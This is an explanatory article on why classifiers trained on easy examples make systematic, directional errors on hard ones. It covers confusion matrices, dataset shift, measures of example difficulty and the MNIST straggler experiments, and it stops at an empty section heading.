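# Systematic errors of classifiers trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones

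## Classifiers, training sets and kinds of error

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one category from a fixed list. Developers usually build one by fitting it to examples whose categories they already know. Suppose a developer fits an animal classifier only to clear side views of cats and dogs. It is almost always right on new side views, but when the animals are out of focus, or curled up with legs and muzzle out of sight, it labels nearly all of them "dog". Almost all of its mistakes are therefore cats labeled as dogs, whereas random guessing would mislabel about half the cats and half the dogs.

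The clear side views are easy examples and the blurred, curled-up animals are hard ones, provided that a stated measure of difficulty ranks them that way. Accuracy can fall steeply between the two. In *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, Pukowski and Lu (2024) classed handwritten digits as hard if a partly trained network still got them wrong. Networks trained only on the other digits then got 14–19% of the hard ones right, compared with 10% for random guessing. Other questions are why the errors have a structure when the classifier never met such inputs in training, how a developer can see that structure if a single accuracy figure hides it, and how much worse the problem gets when one class is far more common among the hard examples than it was among the easy ones.

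### From an input to a label

Each category on the list is a class, and the correct class of an example is its label. Features are the properties of the input that the classifier uses to decide. A person can choose them, as with muzzle length or ear shape, or a neural network can compute them as numbers from the pixels. The training set is the collection of labelled examples to which the developer fits the classifier. The test set is a separate collection of labelled examples used only to count the classifier's mistakes.

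Most classifiers turn the features into one score per class and output the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can pass for probabilities. If the dog score is d and the cat score is c, the softmax probability of "dog" is

exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(c)).

Scores of 3 for dog and 1 for cat give dog a softmax probability of 0.88. Scores of −3 and −5 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. A photograph that fits neither class well can therefore be labelled "dog" with high probability, since there is no "neither" class and the two probabilities must add up to one. So a softmax probability of 0.88 does not guarantee that the classifier is right 88% of the time, especially on inputs unlike the training set.

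The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the scores of two classes cross and the output switches from one class to the other. With two features and scores that are weighted sums of them, the boundary between two classes is a straight line. Three classes can divide the plane into regions that meet at a single point, a pattern that *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares to a peace sign. A neural network can have a far more complicated boundary.

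An example's margin is its signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong one. For two classes, *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives the standard formula as y · f(x), where the label y is +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f(x) decides the class. This formula gives a score rather than a distance, but for a linear classifier, dividing it by the length of the weight vector gives the distance. Suppose dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, and f(x) = d − c, where d is the dog score and c is the cat score. A curled-up cat with a dog score of 3 and a cat score of 1 then has a margin of −2. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. A margin just below zero is a narrow error that a slightly different training set might have corrected, while a large negative margin is a confident error.

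### Reading a confusion matrix

Now let the developer test the animal classifier on 100 hard cats and 100 hard dogs, with these invented results:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Dog | 3 | 97 | 100 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Its rows are the true classes, its columns are the predicted classes, and its cells count examples, so the correct predictions lie on the diagonal. (Some authors swap rows and columns, which is worth checking before reading anything into a published matrix.)

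Accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, here (12 + 97) / 200, or 54.5%. It is usually compared with the chance level, the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 25% for four. This classifier is only 4.5 percentage points above chance.

Recall, computed along a row, is the share of a class's examples that the classifier assigns to that class. It is 12% for cats and 97% for dogs, whereas flipping a fair coin would give about 50% for each. Precision, computed down a column, is the share of examples given a particular prediction that actually belong to that class. It is 97 / 185, or about 52%, for "dog" and 12 / 15, or 80%, for "cat". The prediction "cat" is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the classifier rarely makes it.

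The two rows of the table are nearly alike, 12 to 88 and 3 to 97. If they were identical, the prediction would carry no information about the animal. *TopoPerception* (2025) found something close to this when it tested large vision-language models, which take images and text together, on the global structure of images. At the easiest level, each model's spread of answers was almost the same whatever the correct answer was, so none of the models was getting much from the image. Two Gemini 2.5 models were biased towards option C, and OpenAI's o3 was strongly biased towards option A. OpenAI's o4-mini spread its answers more evenly and scored 19.67%, about what guessing would give.

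### Scattered and systematic error

Accuracy alone cannot separate a classifier that is a little unreliable everywhere from one that has lost a whole class. Take 400 photographs, 100 each of cats, dogs, horses and sheep. A scattered classifier gets 70 of every class right and spreads the other 30 evenly, ten to each wrong class. Its accuracy is 280 / 400, or 70%. A lopsided classifier produces this matrix instead:

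| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted horse | Predicted sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Horse | 2 | 3 | 93 | 2 |
| Sheep | 2 | 2 | 3 | 93 |

The diagonal again adds up to 280, so the accuracy is still 70%. But the classifier now labels nearly all cats as dogs, and fewer than half of its "dog" predictions (93 of 197) are correct. It in effect treats cats and dogs as one class, which it still separates well from horses and sheep.

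The difference affects how the errors can be fixed. Suppose that three retrained copies of the scattered classifier make mistakes independently. A majority vote among them, with a random pick when all three disagree, raises accuracy from 70% to about 83%. If three copies of the lopsided classifier all label cats as "dog", the majority vote is also "dog" and cat recall stays the same. Such errors are called systematic because they recur in a predictable direction across examples, training runs or models.

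Other papers define systematic errors differently. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines them by a common cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, so that one fix removes many of them. It treats random errors as the practical limit on a system's performance. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), on medical images, uses "systematic failure" for a coherent subset of the data, such as one type of X-ray view, on which a classifier consistently does worse. This definition identifies where the errors occur but not which class the classifier wrongly predicts. Defining systematic errors by their direction lets a developer find them in a confusion matrix without knowing their cause, but the cause still has to be found.

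*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment close to the opening picture of blurred animals. People and three networks assigned the same distorted photographs to one of 16 categories. As the distortion grew, people kept using all the categories about equally often, while the networks came to use only a few. Under strong noise, the network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every photograph. Under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's patterns, it answered "dog" or "bird".

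Class frequency in the training data may well contribute to such errors, but it cannot be the whole cause. A network without usable evidence could sensibly fall back on the most common training class. However, in an earlier round of these experiments, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), two networks gave a single answer to every very noisy image, but the favoured classes usually differed between distortions and did not match the class frequencies of the training data.

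In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the same data from people and decade-old networks to test whether, for each pair of classes, mistakes in one direction outnumbered those in the other. People's errors were imbalanced in 71% of pairs and the networks' in only 54%, but the networks' imbalances were more than three times as large. The class that received the most errors changed from one distortion to the next. Fifteen more recent systems also had fewer imbalanced pairs than people, but larger imbalances. On the full ImageNet benchmark, which has a thousand classes, the errors of three networks fell on the equivalent of roughly 4 to 24 classes, whereas diffuse errors would have covered about 46.

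General-purpose models also make systematic errors. *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) asked several of them to name what was wrong with a damaged image, and Qwen-VL-8B labelled nearly all the foggy, low-resolution and colour-damaged images "blur". This error is less serious than it looks, because a low-resolution image is in a sense blurred and the models had no training on the test's own categories. Part of the confusion may be over what the category names mean.

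*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the curled-up cat example. The researchers rendered 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each image. Five vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them scored only 70.1% on rotated ones, where chance is 50% and people scored 98.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled another network, EfficientNet. But even on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the best score was 82%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached 97.7% on the rotated objects, so the weakness is not inherent in machine vision.

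Errors also recur across models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because a wrong key marks every model that gives the right answer as making the same mistake. The agreement is still a reason not to expect a second model to catch the errors of the first.

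### Two ways for test data to differ from training data

In the opening example, the test photographs came from a different population than the training photographs. This often happens by accident when data is collected. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of social surveys, which over-represent people who are easy to reach, such as students at the researcher's own university, and under-represent or leave out prisoners.

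Statisticians distinguish two simple forms of such a change. Write P for probabilities in the training data and Q for probabilities in the test data, with x for the input and y for the label. Under covariate shift, a notion that goes back to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000, different inputs occur but each input keeps the same label probabilities:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

Under prior shift, which also goes by the names label shift and target shift, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class stay the same:

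P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x | y) = Q(x | y).

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of covariate shift, a move from photographs to cartoons of the same animals. Prior shift occurs when, for example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Prior shift alone doesn't change recall, but it can change accuracy greatly. If the two-class table above had come from 200 cats and 1,800 dogs, with the same recall for each, the classifier would have been right 1,770 times out of 2,000. Its accuracy would have been 88.5% instead of 54.5%, though it would still have missed 88% of the cats.

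The two forms can overlap. When the input completely determines the label, as a clear photograph of a cat does, P(y | x) cannot change, so a change in class shares satisfies both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which the inputs within each class also change. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a developer cannot tell from the data alone which kind of shift has occurred.

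Moving from easy to hard examples usually mixes the two kinds of shift. Suppose that cats curl up more often than dogs. The easy photographs might then be half cats and the hard ones 70% cats, so the class shares change. The inputs within each class change too. The easy cats are standing in profile and the hard ones are curled up, so P(x | y) differs, which prior shift does not allow. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in which both factors change at once (for instance, class shares and the inputs within each class) impossible to solve. Later work has defined joint shifts that include both simple forms as special cases, but every such method still has to assume that something stays fixed. Without any assumption, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, the labels "cat" and "dog" could be swapped while the photographs stayed the same, and no classifier could detect the change.

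Even the label probabilities, P(y | x), can change, depending on how the developer defines a hard example. Suppose hard examples are those that a first classifier gets wrong, and two blurred photographs look exactly alike, though one shows a cat and the other a dog. The classifier labels both "dog", so the cat goes into the hard subset and the dog into the easy one. For that image, the probability of "dog" is therefore 1 among the easy examples and 0 among the hard ones. Sorting the photographs by blur, without using the labels, would have put both in the same subset.

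## What makes an example easy or hard

Sorting photographs by blur and sorting them by a classifier's mistakes can produce different hard subsets, so readers need to know which measure of difficulty was used to interpret a claim about "hard examples". Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such measures, many of them for other purposes, such as finding wrong labels or shrinking a training set.

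### Four kinds of difficulty

Ambiguous, atypical, degraded and mislabelled inputs are all called "hard". In the cat-and-dog training set, an ambiguous photograph might show a curled-up ball of fur with its head hidden. The photographer knows it is a cat, but the picture could equally show a dog. An atypical photograph might be a sharp picture of the only hairless cat in the collection. A degraded one might show an ordinary cat under heavy blur, and a mislabelled one might be a clear side view of a cat labelled "dog".

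These four examples need different treatment. Training on more photographs of hairless cats would help with the hairless cat, and the mislabelled photograph only needs the correct label. Training on blurred photographs may help with the blurred cat, as long as the image keeps enough detail to recognise it. Nothing helps with the ball of fur, because if half of all such balls of fur are cats, no classifier can get more than half of them right on average from the image alone.

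*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) describes three of these kinds by what differs between the easy and the hard examples. Wrong labels change P(y | x) but not P(x). Atypical and degraded inputs both change P(x) but not P(y | x), and they differ in that an atypical input is a rare member of the original population, while a degraded one falls outside it. In practice the two are hard to separate, since most photograph collections contain some blurred pictures. The scheme does not cover the ball of fur, for which P(y | x) is close to one half to begin with.

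### Scores from a network's training

The simplest measure of an example's difficulty is its margin, the score of the true class minus the highest other score. By the end of training, a large network has usually fitted almost every training example, so the final margins on the training set are little use for telling easy examples from hard ones. Most of the popular measures therefore track the network across epochs, the successive passes over the training set.

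Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin over all T epochs:

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T,

where M_t is the margin at epoch t. A photograph with margins of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 has an area under the margin of 0.2, and one that stays at 3 throughout has an area of 3, though both end in the same place. The measure is meant for wrong labels. If someone labels a bird "dog", all the correctly labelled birds keep raising its bird score, and its margin stays negative for most of training. Unfortunately, correct labels can produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers scrambled 40% of the labels, and up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative area.

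EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", is the length of the network's error vector early in training:

EL2N = average over training runs of √( Σ (p_k − y_k)² ),

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes this comes to √2 · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled class, so it runs from 0 to about 1.41. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, computed it a few epochs into training and averaged it over ten runs. They could then discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10, the ten-class companion of CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy. The top of the ranking is a mixture of outliers, odd angles, unusual backgrounds and wrong labels. When they trained on only 40% of the images, the best selection left out the 500 or so with the highest scores.

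A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly and then misclassifies it the next time it appears in training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted these events and ranked examples that the network never learnt as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. Across five runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset had no forgetting events, compared with 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the images with changed labels were the most forgotten, and all of them had at least one forgetting event.

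Prediction depth measures how many layers a network needs before its answer settles. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) find, after each layer, the 30 training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's, and take their most common label. The depth is the first layer where this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer. It does not depend on whether that answer is correct, and researchers can compute it for both training examples and new ones.

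Two measures of agreement across an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, are easy to confuse. The first is the number of networks that are right, which requires the label to compute. The second is the number that give the same answer, right or wrong.

### Scores from neighbours, people and test theory

Other measures don't use the classifier under test. The survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) recommends k-disagreeing neighbours, the percentage of an example's k nearest neighbours in the dataset that have a different label. If four of a cat photograph's five nearest neighbours are labelled "dog", its score is 80%. The score depends on the distance measure, since two photographs can have similar pixels just because both show a lawn.

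Difficulty can also be measured by the share of people who answer correctly, the time they take, or how much they agree with one another. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) uses agreement among volunteers who classify wildlife photographs. Such projects often also use agreement to decide which labels to trust, so a strict threshold removes hard images along with doubtful labels. In this study, lowering the threshold let in more wrong labels but still raised test accuracy, especially on images that volunteers found difficult.

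Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of questions together with the ability of the people who answer them. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and β the question's difficulty. On a question with a difficulty of 1, a test-taker with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance of being right. The chance is 27% at an ability of 0, 50% at 1 and 88% at 3. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of right and wrong answers.

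Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used language models as the test-takers, collecting existing answers from more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. When every test-taker answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions exactly as the share of correct answers does. It is more informative only when different test-takers answer different questions. It also gives each question a single difficulty, so it cannot represent a question that is hard for one type of network and easy for another.

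### The measures applied to the four photographs

In the table below, the early probabilities are invented, and the margins and EL2N scores are calculated from them. The other entries are predictions based on the definitions and experiments above.

| Measure | Ambiguous (head hidden) | Atypical (hairless cat) | Degraded (blurred cat) | Mislabelled (clear cat, labelled "dog") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
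| Early probability of the given label | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Margin at that point | 0 | −0.85 | −1.39 | −2.94 |
| EL2N | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Area under the margin | near zero | low | low | strongly negative |
| Forgetting events | several | several | several | most, or never learnt |
| Prediction depth when left out of training | deep | deep | deep, or shallow if it resembles a dog | shallow |
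| Answers of separate networks | split | split | split, or mostly "dog" | nearly all "cat" |
| Neighbours with a different label | about half | many | unpredictable | nearly all |
| People who choose the given label | about half | nearly all | fewer as blur grows | almost none |
| People's response time | slow | fast | slow | fast |
| Rasch difficulty, networks as test-takers | medium | high | high | very high |

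The mislabelled photograph is the hardest of the four by every measure that uses the given label, but one of the easiest by the measures that don't, because it is a clear picture of a cat. The hairless cat is hard for networks and easy for people.

Two measures together can separate examples that one measure would group together. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, and compared each image's prediction depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was left out. Small garden birds had a shallow prediction depth in both cases. Birds in flight against a blue sky were shallow when left out, because the networks quickly classified them as aeroplanes, but deep when the networks had to learn them as birds. Mislabelled images show the same pattern. Ostriches were deep when left out and shallow in training, while unclear photographs and rare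 subgroups were deep in both cases.

The birds in the sky matter most for systematic error. Shallow predictions tended to be the same in every network, even when they were wrong, whereas deep ones often changed with the random seed and the choice of training images. Shallow errors are therefore likely to recur in the same direction, while deeper ones are more likely to vary.

For the 100 images that most resembled the ostrich case, a vote of neighbours after layer 4 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. This result is of limited use because finding these images requires their labels, and choosing them for their shallow depth in training already favours images that an early vote gets right.

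Seedat and colleagues tested 13 measures by planting eight kinds of hard example in datasets and checking which measures found them. Measures that follow the network's confidence through training, including the area under the margin, did best overall, but results varied by kind, and atypical images were harder to find than random label errors. All the measures did worse as the share of hard examples grew, and none identifies which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) rescales several measures and averages them into one hardness score. Averaging evens out the quirks of each measure, but it also gives the hairless cat and the mislabelled cat similarly high scores.

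### How far the measures disagree

The measures based on training do correlate with one another. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared ten of them on CIFAR-10, mostly averaged over 40 training runs. Every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single underlying component accounted for about 85% of the variation. But few developers can do 40 runs. When the researchers averaged over five runs and then over a different five, between 5% and 20% of the images switched between the easy half and the hard half. Difficulty also depended on the type of network, so strongly that the scores of just eight images could be used to tell two designs apart.

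Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*, removed the easiest examples from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the area under the margin, EL2N or forgetting events to measure hardness. Switching measures changed between 10% and 60% of the removed examples, depending on how many they removed. When they removed 20% of CIFAR-10, more than 40% of the removed images changed with the measure.

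The two results are compatible. Two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.75 share only about 60% of the examples in their lowest fifths, so measures can agree broadly and still select different sets of easy examples. Two unrelated measures that each removed 90% of a dataset would share about 90% of the removed examples by chance, so the low end of the range isn't evidence of agreement.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the measures are constructed. Over eight networks, 4,163 CIFAR-10 images had no forgetting events, and another 3,430 had one event in one network, so removing the 5,000 easiest images means picking 837 of those 3,430 at random. Pukowski and Osmani computed EL2N at epoch 20 of 200, when the network had barely begun to learn the hard images, and it ranked those images inconsistently. The area under the margin was the most stable of the three measures. However, CIFAR-100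 contains some identical pairs of images with different labels, and the area under the margin placed both images in such pairs among the hardest without showing which label was wrong.

Measures of difficulty based on people agree less well with those based on models. Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and similar properties, and found mostly weak or negative correlations. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in school word problems. In MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, answer length correlated with difficulty at −0.28. None of these properties measures how many people get a question wrong, so the comparison is partly between models and rules of thumb about what people find hard.

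Studies that measure people's answers find a moderate link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), people and video models predicted what objects in a video would do, and difficulty for people correlated with difficulty for models at 0.38. Single models may be too noisy for a fair comparison. *FriendBench* (2026) asked people and 26 models to judge how familiar two people were with each other. The best single model's accuracy on each pair correlated with people's accuracy at −0.04 for text and 0.45 for video, and averaging over many models showed the shared difficulty more clearly. Difficulty can also match better for whole classes than for single examples. In *GeoHard* (2024), three different language models sorted sentence pairs into "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The neutral class was the hardest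 for all three and caused the most disagreement among human annotators.

### Images that nearly every network gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) applied ensemble agreement to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 11 networks that differed as much as possible in design and training. They called the 46.0% of images that at most one network got wrong "trivial", and the 11.5% that at most one got right "impossible". The networks could differ much only on the remaining 42.5%.

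Chance cannot produce such a split between images that every network gets right and images that every network gets wrong. In a companion test, 13 variants of one network averaged 69% accuracy. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If their errors had been independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and wrong on almost none. Known label errors explained only a small part of the images that every network got wrong.

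When people who had never studied machine learning were shown one trivial and one impossible image, they picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. The test compared only these extremes, so it doesn't show that people could rank the images in between. Other observers found several kinds of object, no main object or an odd presentation more often in the impossible images than in the trivial ones. Networks averaged 61% accuracy on images with a normal presentation and 34% on those with a very odd one, but no single property explained the split between trivial and impossible images.

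It is tempting to read these results as proof that all networks make the same systematic errors, but they don't go that far. Meding and colleagues measured agreement with error consistency, written κ, which records only whether two networks are right or wrong on the same image:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

Two networks that are each right on 70% of images will by chance both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them. A κ of 0.7, about what the researchers found, means they do so on about 87%. If three networks label a curled-up cat "dog", "fox" and "cushion", κ counts them as fully agreeing on that image because all three are wrong, yet their errors have no common direction. With only two classes, networks that fail together must give the same wrong label, but with ImageNet's thousand classes each image has 999 possible wrong labels. The shared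 wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found among language models are direct evidence of a common direction, which the impossible images alone don't provide.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell close to zero for many pairs of networks. They concluded that these images had obscured real differences between network designs. That is plausible, but removing images on which almost all networks agree is bound to lower agreement, which explains part of the fall.

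### The circularity objection

If "hard" means "misclassified by a model", low accuracy on hard examples follows partly from the definition. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right on every photograph, and a researcher calls the photographs it gets wrong hard. The classifier then scores 0% on the hard photographs and 100% on the easy ones, although no photograph is harder than any other. A second classifier with the same 80% chance, whose errors are independent of the first's, would score about 80% on both.

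The way hard examples are selected can also build in the direction of the errors. The two-class table in the previous section had 88 cats labelled "dog" and 3 dogs labelled "cat". A hard subset made of those 91 mistakes would be 97% cats, and the classifier would label all of them "dog". Anyone who saw only this subset would find a complete collapse of the pair and a severe class imbalance, but the selection would have produced or exaggerated both.

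One reply is to measure difficulty with some models and test others. Kordi and colleagues checked their scores on the Qwen3 language models, which they had not used to compute them, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. This rules out the kind of luck in the 80% example. But models that learn from similar data can share a weakness, in which case "hard" still means "hard for models like these". Choosing a very different reference model only partly solves this, because the reference also has to be good. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) found that a reference model with scattered confusions gives difficulty scores that are mostly noise, whereas a better model's confusions follow a clear pattern, such as labelling cats as dogs.

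Human measures of difficulty don't depend on the tested model, but selecting examples by them can still mislead. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* reports that on the videos that fewer than half of the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and the video model V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%. The model's lead of almost 20 points is weak evidence that it is better, because the researchers chose these videos for people's failures and 50.4% is about what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. When people disagree about an example, its label is also in doubt, because labels usually come from people.

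The remaining option is to define difficulty before training, for example by the amount of blur, the angle of rotation or the number of neighbouring examples with a different label. This removes the dependence on the tested classifier's errors, but the chosen property may have little to do with how hard classifiers find an example. In a preliminary test by Pukowski and Osmani, no measure based on the data alone correlated significantly with class accuracy on CIFAR-10. They point out that class accuracy is itself a product of the model, so using it to judge the measures brings back the dependence on classifier errors and may favour measures based on models.

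Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, defined difficulty in two ways before testing the models. For naming organisms, they called a group hard if it was in the rarest third of a large image collection. This measure doesn't depend on the tested models' answers, but a rare bird with striking plumage may be easy to recognise. For deciding whether two photographs show the same animal, they used a separate vision network to find different animals that look alike and photographs of one animal that look different. On these hard pairs, 17 of 18 models scored below chance. The pairs were chosen so that any model judging by overall appearance would get them wrong, so the result is good evidence that the models rely on appearance, but a poor estimate of how often they would fail on ordinary pairs.

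## Image classifiers trained only on easy examples

The simplest test of easy-to-hard transfer is to split a dataset by difficulty, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other. In 2024, Pukowski and Lu did this with three datasets of 70,000 small greyscale images each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

### How the hard digits are chosen

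The measure of difficulty comes from physics-style experiments on how a network arranges its data while it learns. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. The network represents each image as a point, so each class forms a cloud of points. For the first 30 to 40 epochs, the two clouds shrank and moved apart. Then they slowly expanded and moved back towards each other.

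At the turning point, the network still misclassified about 800 of the 8,192 images, which are called "stragglers". When the researchers retrained the network without the stragglers, the clouds only shrank, but when they removed the same number of random images instead, the clouds still expanded. So fitting the stragglers apparently makes the clouds less compact. Networks with different starting weights had largely the same stragglers.

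Pukowski and Lu extended the method to ten classes. They measured the size of a class's cloud by its squared radius,

R² = (1 / 2n²) · Σ ‖x − y‖²,

where n is the number of images in the class and the sum runs over all pairs of their points x and y. This equals the average squared distance of the points from the centre of the cloud. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the points came from the first of these layers. Every five epochs, starting after epoch 20, the program compared each class's radius with its previous value. The first time a radius had grown, the program saved the network, and the images of that class that the saved network got wrong became the class's stragglers. All ten classes' stragglers together form the hard subset. (The paper's introduction has the turning point backwards, as a change from expanding to contracting.) Because the rule stops at the first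 increase, a random wobble in the radius can end the search too early and make the hard subset too large.

MNIST had one hard image for every 13 easy ones, or about 5,000 hard images in all, while FashionMNIST and KMNIST each had one for every six. These ratios depend on the task as well as the images. In two-class versions of the same datasets, Ciceri and colleagues estimated that stragglers make up 11% of MNIST, 4% of FashionMNIST and 20% of KMNIST. In the ten-class versions, the shares are about 7%, 14% and 14%, so FashionMNIST goes from having the smallest share of stragglers to tying for the largest.

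### Training on one part and testing on the other

Pukowski and Lu divided the stragglers between the training set and the test set in the same proportion as the other images. They then removed hard images from the training set step by step until only easy ones were left, and did the reverse in a second series. At each step they tested on hard and easy images separately. They repeated this with three straggler sets and three networks per set, for nine runs in total.

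On MNIST, networks trained only on easy digits got 14–19% of the hard ones right, near the 10% chance level. Networks trained only on hard digits got 50–61% of the easy ones right, despite having far fewer training images. Adding 3,000 easy digits to their training set raised their accuracy on easy digits to 90–93%. Adding all the hard digits to the easy training set raised accuracy on hard digits only to 18–28%.

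These figures are from the paper's results section. The introduction gives consistent figures for transfer, 15% from easy to hard and 50% from hard to easy, but it also reports that 3,250 extra easy digits raised accuracy on easy digits from 47% to only 80%.

Leaving the hard digits out of training explains only a small part of the low 14–19% accuracy on them. Networks trained on both easy and hard digits still got only 18–28% of the hard ones right, against 97–98% of the easy ones, so the omission lowered accuracy on the hard digits by perhaps 4 to 9 percentage points. The rest of the gap between easy and hard digits exists because the hard ones are difficult for this network however it is trained. This explanation is partly circular, since the hard subset consists of digits that networks with the same design got wrong.

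The design was also weak by ordinary standards. Weighting the easy and hard results by 13 to 1 gives an overall accuracy of about 92%, while convolutional networks passed 99% on MNIST in the 1990s. A network with 99% overall accuracy must classify at least 86% of the stragglers correctly, even if all its errors are stragglers. Most stragglers are therefore learnable, but the experiment doesn't show how well a better network would classify them if trained only on easy digits.

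Adding easy digits to a training set of hard ones also lowered accuracy on the hard ones. Pukowski and Lu compare this to adding examples of a class that is already in the majority. A plausible reason is that the network has to fit both groups with so few units, and the easy digits eventually outnumber the hard ones 13 to 1. If so, accuracy should drop less with a larger network.

Adding hard images to the training set improved performance on easy images in MNIST and KMNIST but reduced it in FashionMNIST, perhaps because FashionMNIST has more wrong labels or is more complex. The split between training and test data made no difference.

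### The same experiment with other measures of difficulty

Pukowski and Lu repeated the MNIST experiment with two measures of a network's uncertainty. One was confidence, which usually means the highest softmax probability. The other was energy, which combines the scores s₁ to s₁₀ of the ten classes into

−log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀)),

a number that is low when at least one score is high. They set the cut-offs so that each measure picked as many hard digits as the straggler method did.

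The sets of hard digits chosen by confidence and by energy overlapped by about 87%. The stragglers overlapped by only 49% with the confidence set and 46% with the energy set, though random sets of this size would overlap by about 7%. The gap between easy and hard accuracy was smaller with the two uncertainty measures than with stragglers. Networks trained only on hard digits classified more than 70% of the easy ones correctly, and adding easy digits to the training set hardly affected accuracy on hard ones.

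The researchers conclude that confidence and energy are worse at finding hard examples, and they propose the size of the gap as a benchmark for such measures. The gap is probably unsuitable as a benchmark, because stragglers are by definition images that a network got wrong, whereas confidence and energy ignore the label. These two measures treat a digit as hard if the network classifies it correctly but with uncertainty, and treat a 4 as easy if the network confidently calls it a 9. A set of past mistakes will nearly always produce a larger gap than a set of uncertain answers, regardless of which is the better guide to difficulty. The choice of measure matters a great deal for systematic errors, because confidence and energy can put the most confident errors in the easy subset. Pukowski's later work, *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025),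 uses the area under the margin and confidence instead of stragglers.

### Removing easy or hard photographs

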